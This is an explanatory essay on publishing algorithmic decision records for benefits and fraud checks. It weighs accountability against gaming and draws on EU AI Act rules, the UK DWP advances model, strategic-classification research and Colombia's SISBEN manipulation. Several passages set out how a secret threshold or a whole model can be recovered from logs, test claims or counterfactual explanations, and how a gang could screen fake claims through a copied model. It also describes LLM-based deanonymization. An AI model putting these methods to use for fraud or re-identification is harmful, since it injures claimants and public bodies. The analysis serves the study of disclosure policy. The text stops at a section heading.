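# Publishing AI decision records: accountability and the risk of gaming

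## What a decision record contains and why people want it published

Governments and companies use software to decide, or to help staff decide, who receives a benefit, whose tax return an inspector examines, which card payments a bank blocks and which posts a platform removes. A decision record is the stored account of one such decision. It contains the inputs, any score, the outcome, the reason, the date and any human review. A decision log is a collection of these records, whether or not anyone outside the organisation can read it. Campaigners, journalists and legislators have pressed for access because people outside the organisation otherwise know only their own results. Operators often reply that publishing the records would teach people to cheat.

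European law has so far concentrated on keeping records rather than publishing them, and neither Article 12 nor Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone to publish a log. High-risk systems must log events automatically throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page lists the start of that duty as December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

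### An invented benefit claim

In this invented example, an agency pays a flat £400 to tenants who cannot cover this month's rent. To detect made-up tenancies, it uses a simple model that adds up points for four facts about each claim. Claims that score 60 or more go to a caseworker. The agency pays claims below 60 without review, except for one in fifty that it picks at random to check.

| Input | Rule | This claim | Points |
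|---|---|---|---|
| Age of bank account | 30 points if under 90 days | 40 days | 30 |
| Time at address | 20 points if under six months | 4 months | 20 |
| Monthly rent | 25 points if above £800 | £850 | 25 |
| Phone number | 40 points if on another open claim | On no other claim | 0 |
| Total | Caseworker at 60 or more | | 75 |

The rest of the record shows that the claim came in on 3 March, a caseworker telephoned the landlord, and the agency paid on 6 March, giving the reason "tenancy confirmed". The claimant was honest and waited three days. If the rent had been £790, the total would have been 50 and the money would probably have arrived the same day.

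The decision rule is the formula and cut-offs that turn the inputs into an outcome. A threshold is a value at which the outcome changes, such as the £800 and the 60 in this claimant's case. A review trigger is a condition that sends a case to a human reviewer, an audit or an investigation. Each input is a proxy, a measurable feature that the agency uses because it cannot directly observe whether the tenancy is real.

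Real systems are more complicated but follow the same outline. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to assess requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the model gives each request a risk score, and staff review those above a threshold. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a public register, staff also receive a control group of requests, and the department does not tell them the score or even that the model made the referral.

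### What outsiders do with the records

Researchers can use decision records to find errors and bias. With ten thousand records from the invented agency, a researcher might notice that caseworkers clear nearly every claimant whom the model flags for a new bank account, a recent move and a high rent together. That combination fits many honest people who have just arrived from abroad to work in an expensive city. A claimant can use a record to contest a decision. If a clerk typed £850 for a rent of £580, the claimant can find the mistake only by seeing the input. A log also lets outsiders check that the operator follows its own rules, for example that no office is quietly sending claims with 50 points to review.

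Another argument for publication concerns incentives. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat an agency or company that makes such decisions as an agent working for the public. An agent whose work nobody can inspect may skimp on it, or try to avoid only the errors that would embarrass it. Secrecy hides these failings, so an operator has a reason to exaggerate the danger of gaming. This is a good reason to ask for evidence when an operator claims that publication would lead to gaming, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

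Disclosure can also clear a system. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the campaign group Foxglove says it learned that caseworkers received a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. It concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing unfair targeting of disabled people. Foxglove complained that the department could have published those facts before introducing the system.

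Few members of the public would read these records. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for the British government, 32 participants spent several weeks discussing public-sector algorithms. They wanted all categories of information to be available somewhere, but expected to look only if something went wrong for them and relied on journalists and researchers to check it. The sample was small and not meant to be representative, but this division of labour is plausible.

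### Gaming, improvement and avoiding a mistake

Three people learn that rent above £800 and a new bank account add points. The first has no tenancy and enters a rent of £790 on the form. The second, who has been sleeping on a friend's sofa, signs a lease, moves in, and applies once she owes rent. The third, an honest tenant with a new account, asks to be paid into an older one to avoid an unnecessary check.

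Only the first is gaming, because he changed what the system measures, but not what it is meant to measure, to get an outcome he does not deserve. The woman with the lease improved her real eligibility, and the tenant with two accounts avoided a wrong decision. Alexandra Sinclair, a research fellow at the legal charity Public Law Project, defines gaming as changing one's behaviour to get a better result without changing the underlying characteristic, which would include the honest tenant. Cofone and Strandburg count only behaviour that leads to an unwarranted outcome. Their definition is more useful here because helping honest people get past a faulty check is a benefit of disclosure.

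In practice, gaming and honest effort are hard to tell apart. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) stresses that a classifier receives only the reported values, while a person's true qualification depends on how those values came about. Strategic classification, the mathematical study of this problem, models people who respond to a decision rule in whatever way benefits them most. Its standard result, restated in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), is that a person takes the easiest action that gets them across the threshold. If cheating is easier than honest effort, a one-off decision cannot encourage honest effort without outside help such as a subsidy. The paper proposes a series of levels with promotion and relegation, in which honest effort can be the better choice in the long run even though gaming stays easier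 at any given moment.

The cost ranking is an assumption, though, and it varies with the decision. A loan applicant who learns the criteria can pay down debt, but someone facing a fraud check has much less to improve. The case for telling claimants the fraud rule therefore rests more on helping honest claimants who are wrongly delayed.

### Four ways publication can do harm

Operators' objections often run together several harms that call for different remedies.

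The familiar kind of gaming is by the people being judged. A claimant has one claim, a few facts they can alter and a good deal to lose. How far they can game the decision depends on how loosely the proxies track the truth and how hard those proxies are to change.

Organised adversaries pose a different problem. A gang can file hundreds of claims under stolen identities, varying one answer at a time and accepting that most will fail. Safeguards for honest people can also help the gang. DWP lets claimants make another request after a refusal, which is fair to someone wrongly refused but also gives a fraudster a second try. Publication may also expose technical details that are useful to hackers. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for the public register, calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and suggests that a tool endangered by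 such disclosure probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

Copying by competitors matters much less to a public body that built its own model than to a firm that paid for a model and sells its use. Cofone and Strandburg find no justification for trade secrecy when a public body built the model, since the public has already paid for the work. DWP's advances model appears to be such a case, because DWP lists no outside supplier for it.

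Leaks of personal data harm the claimant, who did nothing to cause them. Deleting names is at best a partial remedy, because a neighbour who knows that somebody moved in four months ago and pays £850 could still recognise the claim of 3 March and learn that the claimant could not afford the rent.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017), the philosopher Paul de Laat also objects that complex models are so hard to interpret that publishing them would achieve little. This difficulty limits the benefit of disclosure without adding to the harm.

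### Six levels of detail

Granularity means how detailed a disclosure is. The coarsest disclosure reveals only that a system exists. This gives fraudsters almost nothing, since they expect checks, but it lets outsiders ask questions and judge the answers. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of the referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age, sex and race. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contained none of these figures and stated that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". A reader who knew about the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a check before payment, could see that the word "directly" was an important qualification. The next month IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select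 Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of another model, to pick existing claims for review.

A record next gives the system's purpose and data sources, which let an outsider ask whether the operator may lawfully use the data in that way and where a human is involved. Britain has required its central departments to publish such descriptions since 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* counted 125 published entries in the spring of 2026. (The register calls them "records", but each describes a tool, not a decision.) DWP's entry gives the model's purpose, its output (a probability that the request is fraudulent) and its input, "real-time UC claim data". DWP withholds the architecture, the training data, the number of cases and even the model's name under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers law enforcement. A fraudster reading the entry learns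 that the answers on the claim matter, which is already obvious.

A list of features shows whether the operator uses something it shouldn't. Lawyers challenging a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications alleged that it used nationality. Sinclair points out that disclosing this would not have helped anyone cheat, since applicants cannot change their nationality, but would have let people debate whether the tool should use it. She also thinks that publishing a list without weights carries little risk of gaming, and notes that banks and credit bureaux already do this. That holds for a model with many interacting features, but the invented agency's rule has only four, and anyone can guess that an older bank account looks better.

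Aggregate outcomes and error rates reveal a lot about a model's quality. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compared how often the model flagged each group with how often staff then refused the flagged requests. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused the two groups' flagged requests at equivalent rates. Some age groups were flagged more often but had their flagged requests refused less often. DWP judged the concerns minimal and promised to retrain the model. However, the assessment counted a refusal by staff as proof that the flag was right, and age was the only protected characteristic with enough data. Totals also show how much effect the model has. DWP pays 1.4 million advances a year, and the model had directly saved under £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests, according to a letter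 to MPs quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

Cofone and Strandburg hold that publishing outcome distributions and error rates raises no legitimate worry about gaming. That seems right for error rates by group, but it is a little too strong for the overall rate of review, because a would-be cheat can learn from it the odds of being checked.

Records of individual decisions, with reasons, let claimants contest results and let researchers compare similar cases. They also carry most of the privacy risk. Each record shows how the rule was applied to one case, so a large enough set can reveal thresholds that the operator never published.

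An outsider who has the scores, weights and thresholds can recompute each decision and catch any departure from the rule. A fraudster can use the same information to calculate the outcome before applying, and a competitor can use it to copy the finished rule.

### Who is reading

Five audiences want different parts of a decision record. The people judged need their own record and a reason they can dispute. The general public needs to know that the system exists and roughly how well it works. Researchers, including journalists and campaigners, need data in bulk. Regulators may need everything. Competitors would like the model. These groups overlap, and a file on a public website reaches all of them, as well as organised fraudsters, so some laws and proposals give each audience a different level of detail.

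Scholars disagree about how far to rely on regulators. De Laat concludes that for now only oversight bodies should have full transparency. Cofone and Strandburg make public disclosure the default and fall back on auditors or agencies where gaming is a serious risk, warning that these intermediaries have interests of their own. A recent British case shows what the public learns when only a regulator sees the details. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of EU citizens in Britain, asked whether the advances model used nationality. DWP showed it classified material, and the IMA (2026) announced that it was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". It could not publish the details behind that assurance. Whether the assurance is enough depends on how many people would have changed their answers if the details had come out, how many of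 those would have been cheating, and what errors outsiders would have found that the regulator missed. Agencies and platforms in several countries have published some levels of detail and withheld others, and their experience is the best available guide to how much to publish, to whom and when.

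## How a rule can be learned from its records

Suppose the invented agency also pays for urgent repairs, covering whatever sum the tenant claims up to £10,000. It pays claims of £4,370 or less without review and sends every larger one to a caseworker. It keeps this threshold secret but publishes a log showing the amount of each claim and whether a caseworker reviewed it. Anyone can sort the log by amount to find roughly where the threshold is. If the largest claim paid without review was £4,362 and the smallest reviewed claim was £4,381, the threshold lies between them.

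If n claims are spread uniformly at random over a range R, the nearest claim on each side of the threshold is on average about R/(n+1) away, so the gap between those two claims is about 2R/(n+1). Over a range of £10,000, the gap is about £20 with a thousand claims and about £2 with ten thousand. Real claims cluster at common sums, so the gap could be much wider. But a cheat does not need to know the exact threshold, because he can copy the claim for £4,362.

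Someone who can submit test claims can find the threshold without the log. They claim £5,000, wait to see whether a caseworker gets in touch, and halve the remaining range with each further claim. Fourteen halvings can separate 16,384 amounts, so about 14 claims find the threshold to the pound. The tests carry some risk because each one above the threshold puts a false claim in front of a caseworker, so they are useless to a person with one claim and one identity. A gang with a stock of stolen identities can take that risk, and withholding the log does not stop it.

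### Rounding and random review

The agency might round the amounts to bands of £1,000, which gives ten bands of about a hundred claims each. No claim below £4,000 has a review, every claim from £5,000 up has one, and the band in between is mixed, so the threshold must be in that band. If caseworkers reviewed 63 of the hundred claims there, and the amounts are spread evenly, the threshold is about 37% of the way up, at £4,370. Sampling error would usually leave this estimate within £100 of the true threshold. Rounding therefore increases the error from £20 to perhaps £100, which is still much less than the £1,000 width of the band.

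It hardly inconveniences a cheat, who can claim £3,999 and give up £371. It doesn't affect test claims, because the tester knows the exact amounts. But honest readers can no longer tell whether an office is reviewing claims within the mixed band that it should have paid at once.

The agency could also review repair claims at random, as it does rent claims. Suppose it sends one in fifty of the claims below the threshold to a caseworker, and the log does not distinguish these reviews from the others. A single review would then not prove that a claim was above the threshold. The threshold would still be easy to find, because the review rate jumps from 2% to 100% there. Someone with a thousand records could locate it almost as well as before, and a tester would occasionally have to repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

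Random review makes knowing the threshold less valuable to a cheat. If caseworkers check one in fifty of the claims below it, a gang that files a hundred false claims just under the threshold has an 87% chance of having at least one checked, which may lead to the rest. A lone cheat has less to fear, because the same rate of checking lowers the expected value of a false £4,000 claim by only £80, unless a penalty follows. Random review also lets the agency estimate how much fraud there is among small claims, even if the public knows the rule.

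### Recovering a whole model

A log that includes scores reveals far more per record. The agency's rent scheme adds points for four facts, so an outsider has to find five unknowns: the four weights and any points that every claim starts with. These five claims are enough to work them out.

| New account | Recent move | Rent above £800 | Shared phone number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 0 |
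| Yes | Yes | No | No | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 75 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 60 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 70 |

Claims start with no points. High rent adds 25, which is the difference between the second and third rows. The account and the move together add 50, the move and the phone add 60, and the account and the phone add 70. The only values that fit are 30 for the account, 20 for the move and 40 for the phone.

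A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With d features it has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 records with exact scores determine it completely, provided that no record can be worked out from the others. A thousand claims like the first row would reveal no more than that row does. The agency's raw log is harder to learn from because it gives a rent of £850 rather than a "yes", so a reader would also have to find the cut-offs at 90 days, six months and £800.

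Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from examples of its inputs and outputs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated it on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, attacking models in their own accounts. The services returned a probability with each answer. In logistic regression, a common way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, this probability is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the list of features, w the weights and β a constant. This rearranges to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each answer gives one linear equation in w and β. The researchers copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a BigML decision tree built on German credit data with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. The equation-solving attack uses random inputs, so a varied log with precise scores would probably work as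 well as access to the model.

Leaving out the scores slows the copying without preventing it. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to a hundred times as many queries for some models when they had only the final answers, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. They could choose their queries, though, while the reader of a log has only the claims people happened to make.

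In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) work out exactly what can be inferred about a linear rule from such a fixed set of yes-or-no records. Any claim that lies between two approved claims must also succeed. Suppose also that the operator refused claim A and approved claim B. If the changes that turn A into B are applied again to B, the resulting claim must succeed too, because they raise the score by the same amount each time. A computer can check all such combinations quickly, and a fraudster would need to test only the claims that remain undecided.

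Explanations can reveal even more than scores. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "we would have paid at once if your rent had been £800". This reveals a cut-off that might take hundreds of outcomes alone to locate. Otto and colleagues prove that a single exact counterfactual is enough to recover an entire linear rule, however many features it has, if "smallest" means straight-line distance. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction gives the relative weights and its end point fixes the threshold. If the operator instead minimises the sum of the changes, which usually means altering only one feature, an attacker may need one more explanation than there are features. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows how to recover decision trees, and models that combine many trees, exactly.

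Both papers assume that a computer has found the true minimum, so a caseworker's rough advice would reveal less about the rule. There is still a conflict, because fraudsters can learn from the same reasons that claimants can act on.

Researchers have since extended extraction well beyond simple scoring models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this work through image classifiers and translation systems to commercial language models, where researchers recovered part of the weights in 2024. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that no theory yet sets limits on how easily an attacker can copy a given model, and that it remains difficult to protect a model without making it less useful.

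An operator that answers queries can at least watch them for signs of copying. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks at many queries together, because each may look plausible on its own while the evidence accumulates. A published log removes this defence, since a person who downloads a file sends no queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists compromised logs among the sources from which an attacker could train a copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that whoever holds the copy can study it offline, free of the original's access controls and usage limits. A gang could run invented claims through the copy and submit only those that pass.

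### What records reveal about people

Matching a nameless record to a person, known as re-identification, can be easy. As a rough example, suppose the agency receives 10,000 rent claims a year, or about 40 each working day. One in twenty involves a rent of £850, and one in ten comes from somebody who moved in four months ago. A neighbour who knows both facts and the date of the claim would expect only 0.2 other claims to fit, so the match is probably right. If the log contains only the month, about four others fit. If the agency refused all five, the neighbour still learns that the person's claim was refused, without knowing which record is theirs.

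Written notes are harder to anonymize than columns of figures. Earlier re-identification attacks, such as the one on film ratings released by Netflix, needed structured data, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works on raw text. Language models pick out identifying details in a pseudonymous person's writing, search for people with similar details, and compare the best candidates closely. With internet access, the system identified with high precision users of the forum Hacker News and participants in an interview project run by the AI company Anthropic, each of whom would have taken a human investigator hours to identify.

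Those people had written a fair amount about themselves, and a caseworker's ten-word note contains less information. But a note saying that the claimant had just come from Lisbon to work at the local hospital might well be enough. An agency that tested its log against human readers a few years ago should test it again.

If a model learned from past cases, its scores may also reveal whose cases those were, which is known as membership inference. Many models fit their training data more closely than new cases, so an unusually confident score is some evidence that the person was in the data. If a fraud model was trained on past investigations, such a score would suggest that the person had been investigated before. The risk varies a lot with the type of model. A points rule that officials wrote by hand has no training data to leak, but some models directly incorporate individual training cases,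 as Tramèr and colleagues point out. They also note that attacks on training data often work better with full access to a model, which a successful copy provides.

### When people respond to the rule

Knowing a rule does harm only if people act on it in the wrong way. The standard model of strategic classification, from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule. Contestant reads it and changes the features Jury will judge whenever acceptance is worth more than the money or effort the change takes. Jury wants its decisions to match what Contestant deserved before changing anything.

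Their example is a school that uses the number of books at home to predict how well a child will do. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that children from homes with at least 50 books do well, and that any family will buy up to 30 books to win a place. If the school requires 50 books, every family that starts with at least 20 can qualify. If it requires 80, only families that start with at least 50 can. The public rule then makes no mistakes, but families whose children deserved a place may have to buy up to 30 books just to qualify.

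Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from outcomes. Their alternative requires the rule-maker to know roughly what each change costs the person being classified. In their experiments on spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. These estimates are likely to be less accurate for organised fraud. A gang can reuse one forged lease a hundred times, so its cost per claim is tiny and the agency has no good way to estimate it. A standard of proof strict enough to stop the gang might exclude many honest claimants.

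Suppose the school asks for 80 books but keeps the number secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this case, in which applicants guess the rule from a limited number of examples, such as their friends' results. A family with 50 books that guesses 75 will buy 25 and fail. The "price of opacity" is the error rate with the rule hidden minus the error rate with the rule public. It can be large even if the guesses are good, because people stop once they think they have done enough, and many stop just short of the threshold.

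Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when each applicant had few examples to learn from, and by about four when each had 4,096, in a test with simulated applicants on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified borrowers were turned down but would have been approved under a public rule. People with few connections on the site had less to learn from and were worse off.

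Hiding a rule can also improve accuracy. In this model, secrecy changes results only by turning approvals into refusals, and some of those refusals are deserved. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy reduces accuracy overall if it changes more than twice as many results as the public rule gets wrong. The changes can correct at most the public rule's errors, so more than half of them must create new errors. Below that threshold, whether secrecy helps or harms accuracy depends on who is near the cutoff.

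I would not carry this result over to fraud checks.

The loss arises because the lender has raised its bar, expecting honest applicants to make an effort to meet it, and secrecy misdirects that effort. An agency looking for invented tenancies expects no such effort from real tenants, so it avoids most of that loss. A gang also learns differently than Prosper's borrowers do, because it can accept failed claims as a way to learn the rule.

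In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) examine partial disclosure, where the operator publishes several possible rules and privately uses one of them. They assume that applicants are cautious and change their features only if the change would succeed under every published rule. Publishing rules with different weights can raise the best achievable accuracy, whereas publishing a range for the threshold, with everything else known, discourages some changes but cannot raise it. On artificial data designed to show the effect, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one public rule to 94.5% with two candidates and 99.2% with three. Accuracy was typically highest at a middle level of disclosure. Caution is a reasonable assumption about somebody with one application and a lot to lose, but not about a gang, which would try the most lenient rule first.

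Operators also change their rules over time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who know all the past rules but not the current one, much as students know last year's university cut-offs. The applicants respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. When the operator corrects its rule, people keep responding to the old ones until the average reflects the change, so hiding the current rule can multiply the operator's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is the number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same.

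These are worst-case bounds, which assume that the operator does not randomise and that a perfect rule exists for it to find. They compare publishing the current rule with revealing only past rules, which is roughly what a delayed log does. They do not cover cases where nobody has worked out the operator's past rules, or where a gang files enough claims at once to discover the current one.

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024), the operator draws its rule at random for each applicant. The operator can do better if applicants see the rule drawn than if they know only the odds. Applicants come one at a time and can change their features only in limited ways, so this model also excludes a gang that can fabricate every feature. Random review instead uses chance to choose who gets checked, and changing a claim cannot affect that choice.

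A separate argument for openness is that it can lead people to improve. In the hiring model in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a firm cannot observe talent, but it can observe education, which makes people more productive, and a feature that merely correlates with talent, such as wearing glasses. While the firm keeps its use of the second feature secret, talented applicants benefit from it and have less reason to study. Once the firm reveals it, everybody gets glasses, the feature becomes useless, and talented applicants have to study to stand out. The firm can benefit despite losing a good predictor, as long as study raises productivity enough and talented people find it easier. Applicants are often worse off in those cases because they bear the burden of the extra education.

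*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives a simpler example. Car insurers often charge less to people who have taken a driving course. If the course makes them safer drivers, the insurer gains even from those who took it only for the discount. Both arguments need a feature that improves the outcome when people improve it, and fraud checks mostly lack one. Wang and colleagues also assume that nobody can guess the secret feature, but a gang might be able to guess it by submitting many test claims.

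### Which features people can game

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, offer a more practical test for judging a particular system. Under this test, disclosure is a serious problem only when a proxy does not closely follow what the decision should ideally depend on, people can easily alter the proxy, and altering it gets them a decision they do not deserve.

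They also distinguish three ways a decision can go wrong. The data may describe the person incorrectly, the model may predict badly from good data, and the thing it predicts may be a poor substitute for what matters, as when a parole model predicts rearrest instead of violent crime. People can exploit the first two but can't influence the third, so an operator can normally publish what its model predicts. They expect little trouble from false data, because operators can use outside sources and because a question on a form already tells people that the answer may count. They worry most about people who really change their conduct to suit the model.

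False data does matter for the agency's rent feature. A rent above £800 is a loose proxy for an invented tenancy, since many honest tenants pay that much. If the agency relies on the form, a claimant can easily enter a lower figure, and doing so doesn't reduce the payment, which is a flat £400. A cheat who enters £790 can escape review and receive money he should not get. An honest tenant who did the same would be making a false statement, but would receive only what she was due. Publishing the £800 cut-off is therefore risky, mainly because nobody checks the figure. Lying would be harder if the agency compared the figure with a lease, and understating the rent would reduce the claimant's payment if the agency paid more to people with higher rents.

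The shared phone number does better on the first part of the test. Some families and flatmates share a phone, but several open claims on one number are a fairly good sign of a gang. The agency finds the match in its own files, so claimants cannot simply type a better answer. But they can change their conduct by using a new SIM card for each claim. At £5 a card, a gang would spend an extra £1,500 on 300 claims and receive up to £120,000 it was not entitled to. Cofone and Strandburg describe a similar exception to the rule that tight proxies are hard to game: a gang's meeting place is a good clue to drug dealing until the gang learns that the police are watching. Here, naming the feature would be enough to let a gang evade it, even if the agency did not disclose that it is worth 40 points.

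Cofone and Strandburg also expect complexity to protect many models, because a cheat would have to understand how the features combine and change several of them together. The agency's rule is too simple for this protection, since one false answer can be enough. A model with hundreds of features would be too complex for most individuals to cheat. It offers less protection against a gang with a good copy of the model, which can use a computer to try combinations until one passes, without understanding why. Only measurement can settle how many people would go to such trouble, and researchers have tried to measure it with a poverty score in Colombia and phone data in Kenya.

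## Poverty scoring in Colombia and a phone-data experiment in Kenya

In the early 1990s Colombia's government wanted to direct more of its social spending to the poor, so it built an index to identify them. The index, called SISBEN from the Spanish for System of Beneficiary Selection, was meant to measure a family's long-term living conditions rather than temporary hardship. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with a questionnaire, and a computer program combined the answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, schooling, income and family make-up into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below were eligible for subsidised public health insurance. After 2002 the score could also qualify families for other programmes, such as housing improvements and food for the elderly.

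The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but municipalities ran the interviews, chose when to hold them and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997 the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also circulated as a pamphlet.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied what happened next using records from 1994 to 2003 for about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of the country's population. The records contain each family's answers as well as its score. Before the formula was distributed, the number of people at each score changed smoothly around the threshold of 47. From 1998, many more people scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of cases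 just on the favourable side of a known threshold.

### Who changed the answers

A family could lie to the interviewer, the interviewer could write down a different answer, or an official could alter the file afterwards. To narrow this down, Camacho and Conover ran the recorded answers through the formula and compared the results with the recorded scores. Most matched, so whoever lowered the scores had usually supplied false answers rather than changing the scores directly. In a few places the manipulation was cruder. A score of zero is almost impossible under the formula, but 14,354 families in eight municipalities had one, and four municipalities had recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce.

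They then looked for copied answers by finding families whose results on all four parts of the index exactly matched those of another family from the same municipality and month. They kept only the places and months where such matches were unusually common, which left about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

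Some of these matches are probably innocent, because poor families with few possessions give similar answers on a questionnaire. But in one municipality, the files record interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, the same score of 31, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. It is hard to see how families copying from their neighbours could have produced this pattern, or how the supervisor could have missed it.

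The officials who learned the formula also controlled the data, so they needed only a set of answers that scored below 47 and somebody to type them in. A family that knew the formula would still have had to hide its washing machine from an interviewer in its home and show identity cards and birth certificates that matched its story.

Camacho and Conover argue that mayors used SISBEN to win votes. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. In Camacho and Conover's model, a mayor can win votes by holding many interviews shortly before an election or by lowering the scores of people above the threshold, and does more of whichever is easier. In the early years, many Colombians thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped around the elections up to 1997. After that, the jumps disappeared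 and the break at 47 appeared.

The model also predicts more cheating where an extra vote is worth more, and the records support this. In an average mayoral race, the winner finished about 18 percentage points ahead. Compared with a race like that, a tie was associated with a break about 0.18 of a standard deviation larger before the next election. The effect is modest, but the researchers found it only in the six months before an election, not when they repeated the test on other months.

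The evidence on monitoring is weaker. Breaks were smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or more readers of the main national newspaper, but only by 0.04 to 0.08 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of either measure. These results compare different places at fixed points in time, and the newspaper figures come from 2004, after the period in question. Towns with more newspaper readers may also differ in other ways that make cheating rarer.

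### Other explanations, and the cost

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the break. To see whether the formula itself yields more scores just below 47 than just above, they counted all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there. To test whether a recession in 1999 might have caused the break by making people poorer, they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody's benefits depended on the answers, and again found no break. Municipalities might also have got better at finding the poor, but the mix of richer and poorer neighbourhoods in the interviews stayed roughly constant. A recession or better targeting would also have shifted scores in general, without cutting them off at exactly 47.

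This is strong evidence of manipulation, but weaker evidence of how much of it the pamphlet caused. Every municipality got the formula at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. Voters were also learning in those years that they needed a low score, not just an interview, which gave mayors a reason to start lowering scores with or without the formula. And municipalities already had the program that calculated the scores, so an official without the pamphlet could presumably have tried different answers until the score fell below 47, though this would have taken longer.

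In a rough calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people, in a country of about 40 million, had altered scores. Those three million equal a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys. They estimate the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget.

Some of this money may not have been wasted. In the 1993 survey, people in families with a score of 47 lived on about $49 a month each, adjusted for local prices, compared with $36 for those scoring 25 or less and $682 for those above 75. Someone whom an official moved from 50 to 46 was probably still poor. Camacho and Conover leave open whether officials lowered scores for people who were truly in need or for people with political connections. In the first case, they accept that the cheating did some good and that the flaw was in the index. In the second, they think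 the money was probably wasted, because it could have gone to poorer families.

Colombia responded in 2003 with a new questionnaire, a secret new formula, and limits on interviews before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy made it harder for officials to pick the right answers in advance, but Camacho and Conover cite other research documenting that families still gamed the new system.

Secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. The two economists could recompute the scores only because they had the old formula, which had also helped officials to cheat. They found the 45,000 people with identical entries because the planning department gave them the individual records, with dates and the names or codes of staff. An outsider with only the average score in each municipality would have seen none of this.

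### Televisions in Indonesia

Colombia's records give little evidence of how ordinary families respond when they can guess what counts against them. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) tested this across Indonesia in *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. Indonesia also uses a census of household possessions to decide who gets help. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to a census of 25 million households. It did not have to publish any weights, because a family asked about its television can work out that owning one will not help it qualify.

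Six months later, in a separate survey, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions than households elsewhere, but the difference then faded. Television sales and actual SIM card ownership did not change, so the researchers concluded that people had changed their answers rather than their purchases.

That is reassuring about one kind of harm, since families did not go without a television to look poor. It is only indirect evidence on whether benefits went to the wrong people. The census in the other provinces did not include the new questions, so nobody could compare the answers that counted. If a formula uses many possessions, though, a temporary drop in how many families report one of them should move few families across the threshold. The contrast with Colombia is large, likely because each Indonesian family could alter only its own answers and had to guess how they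 affected its score.

### Paying people for how they use their phones

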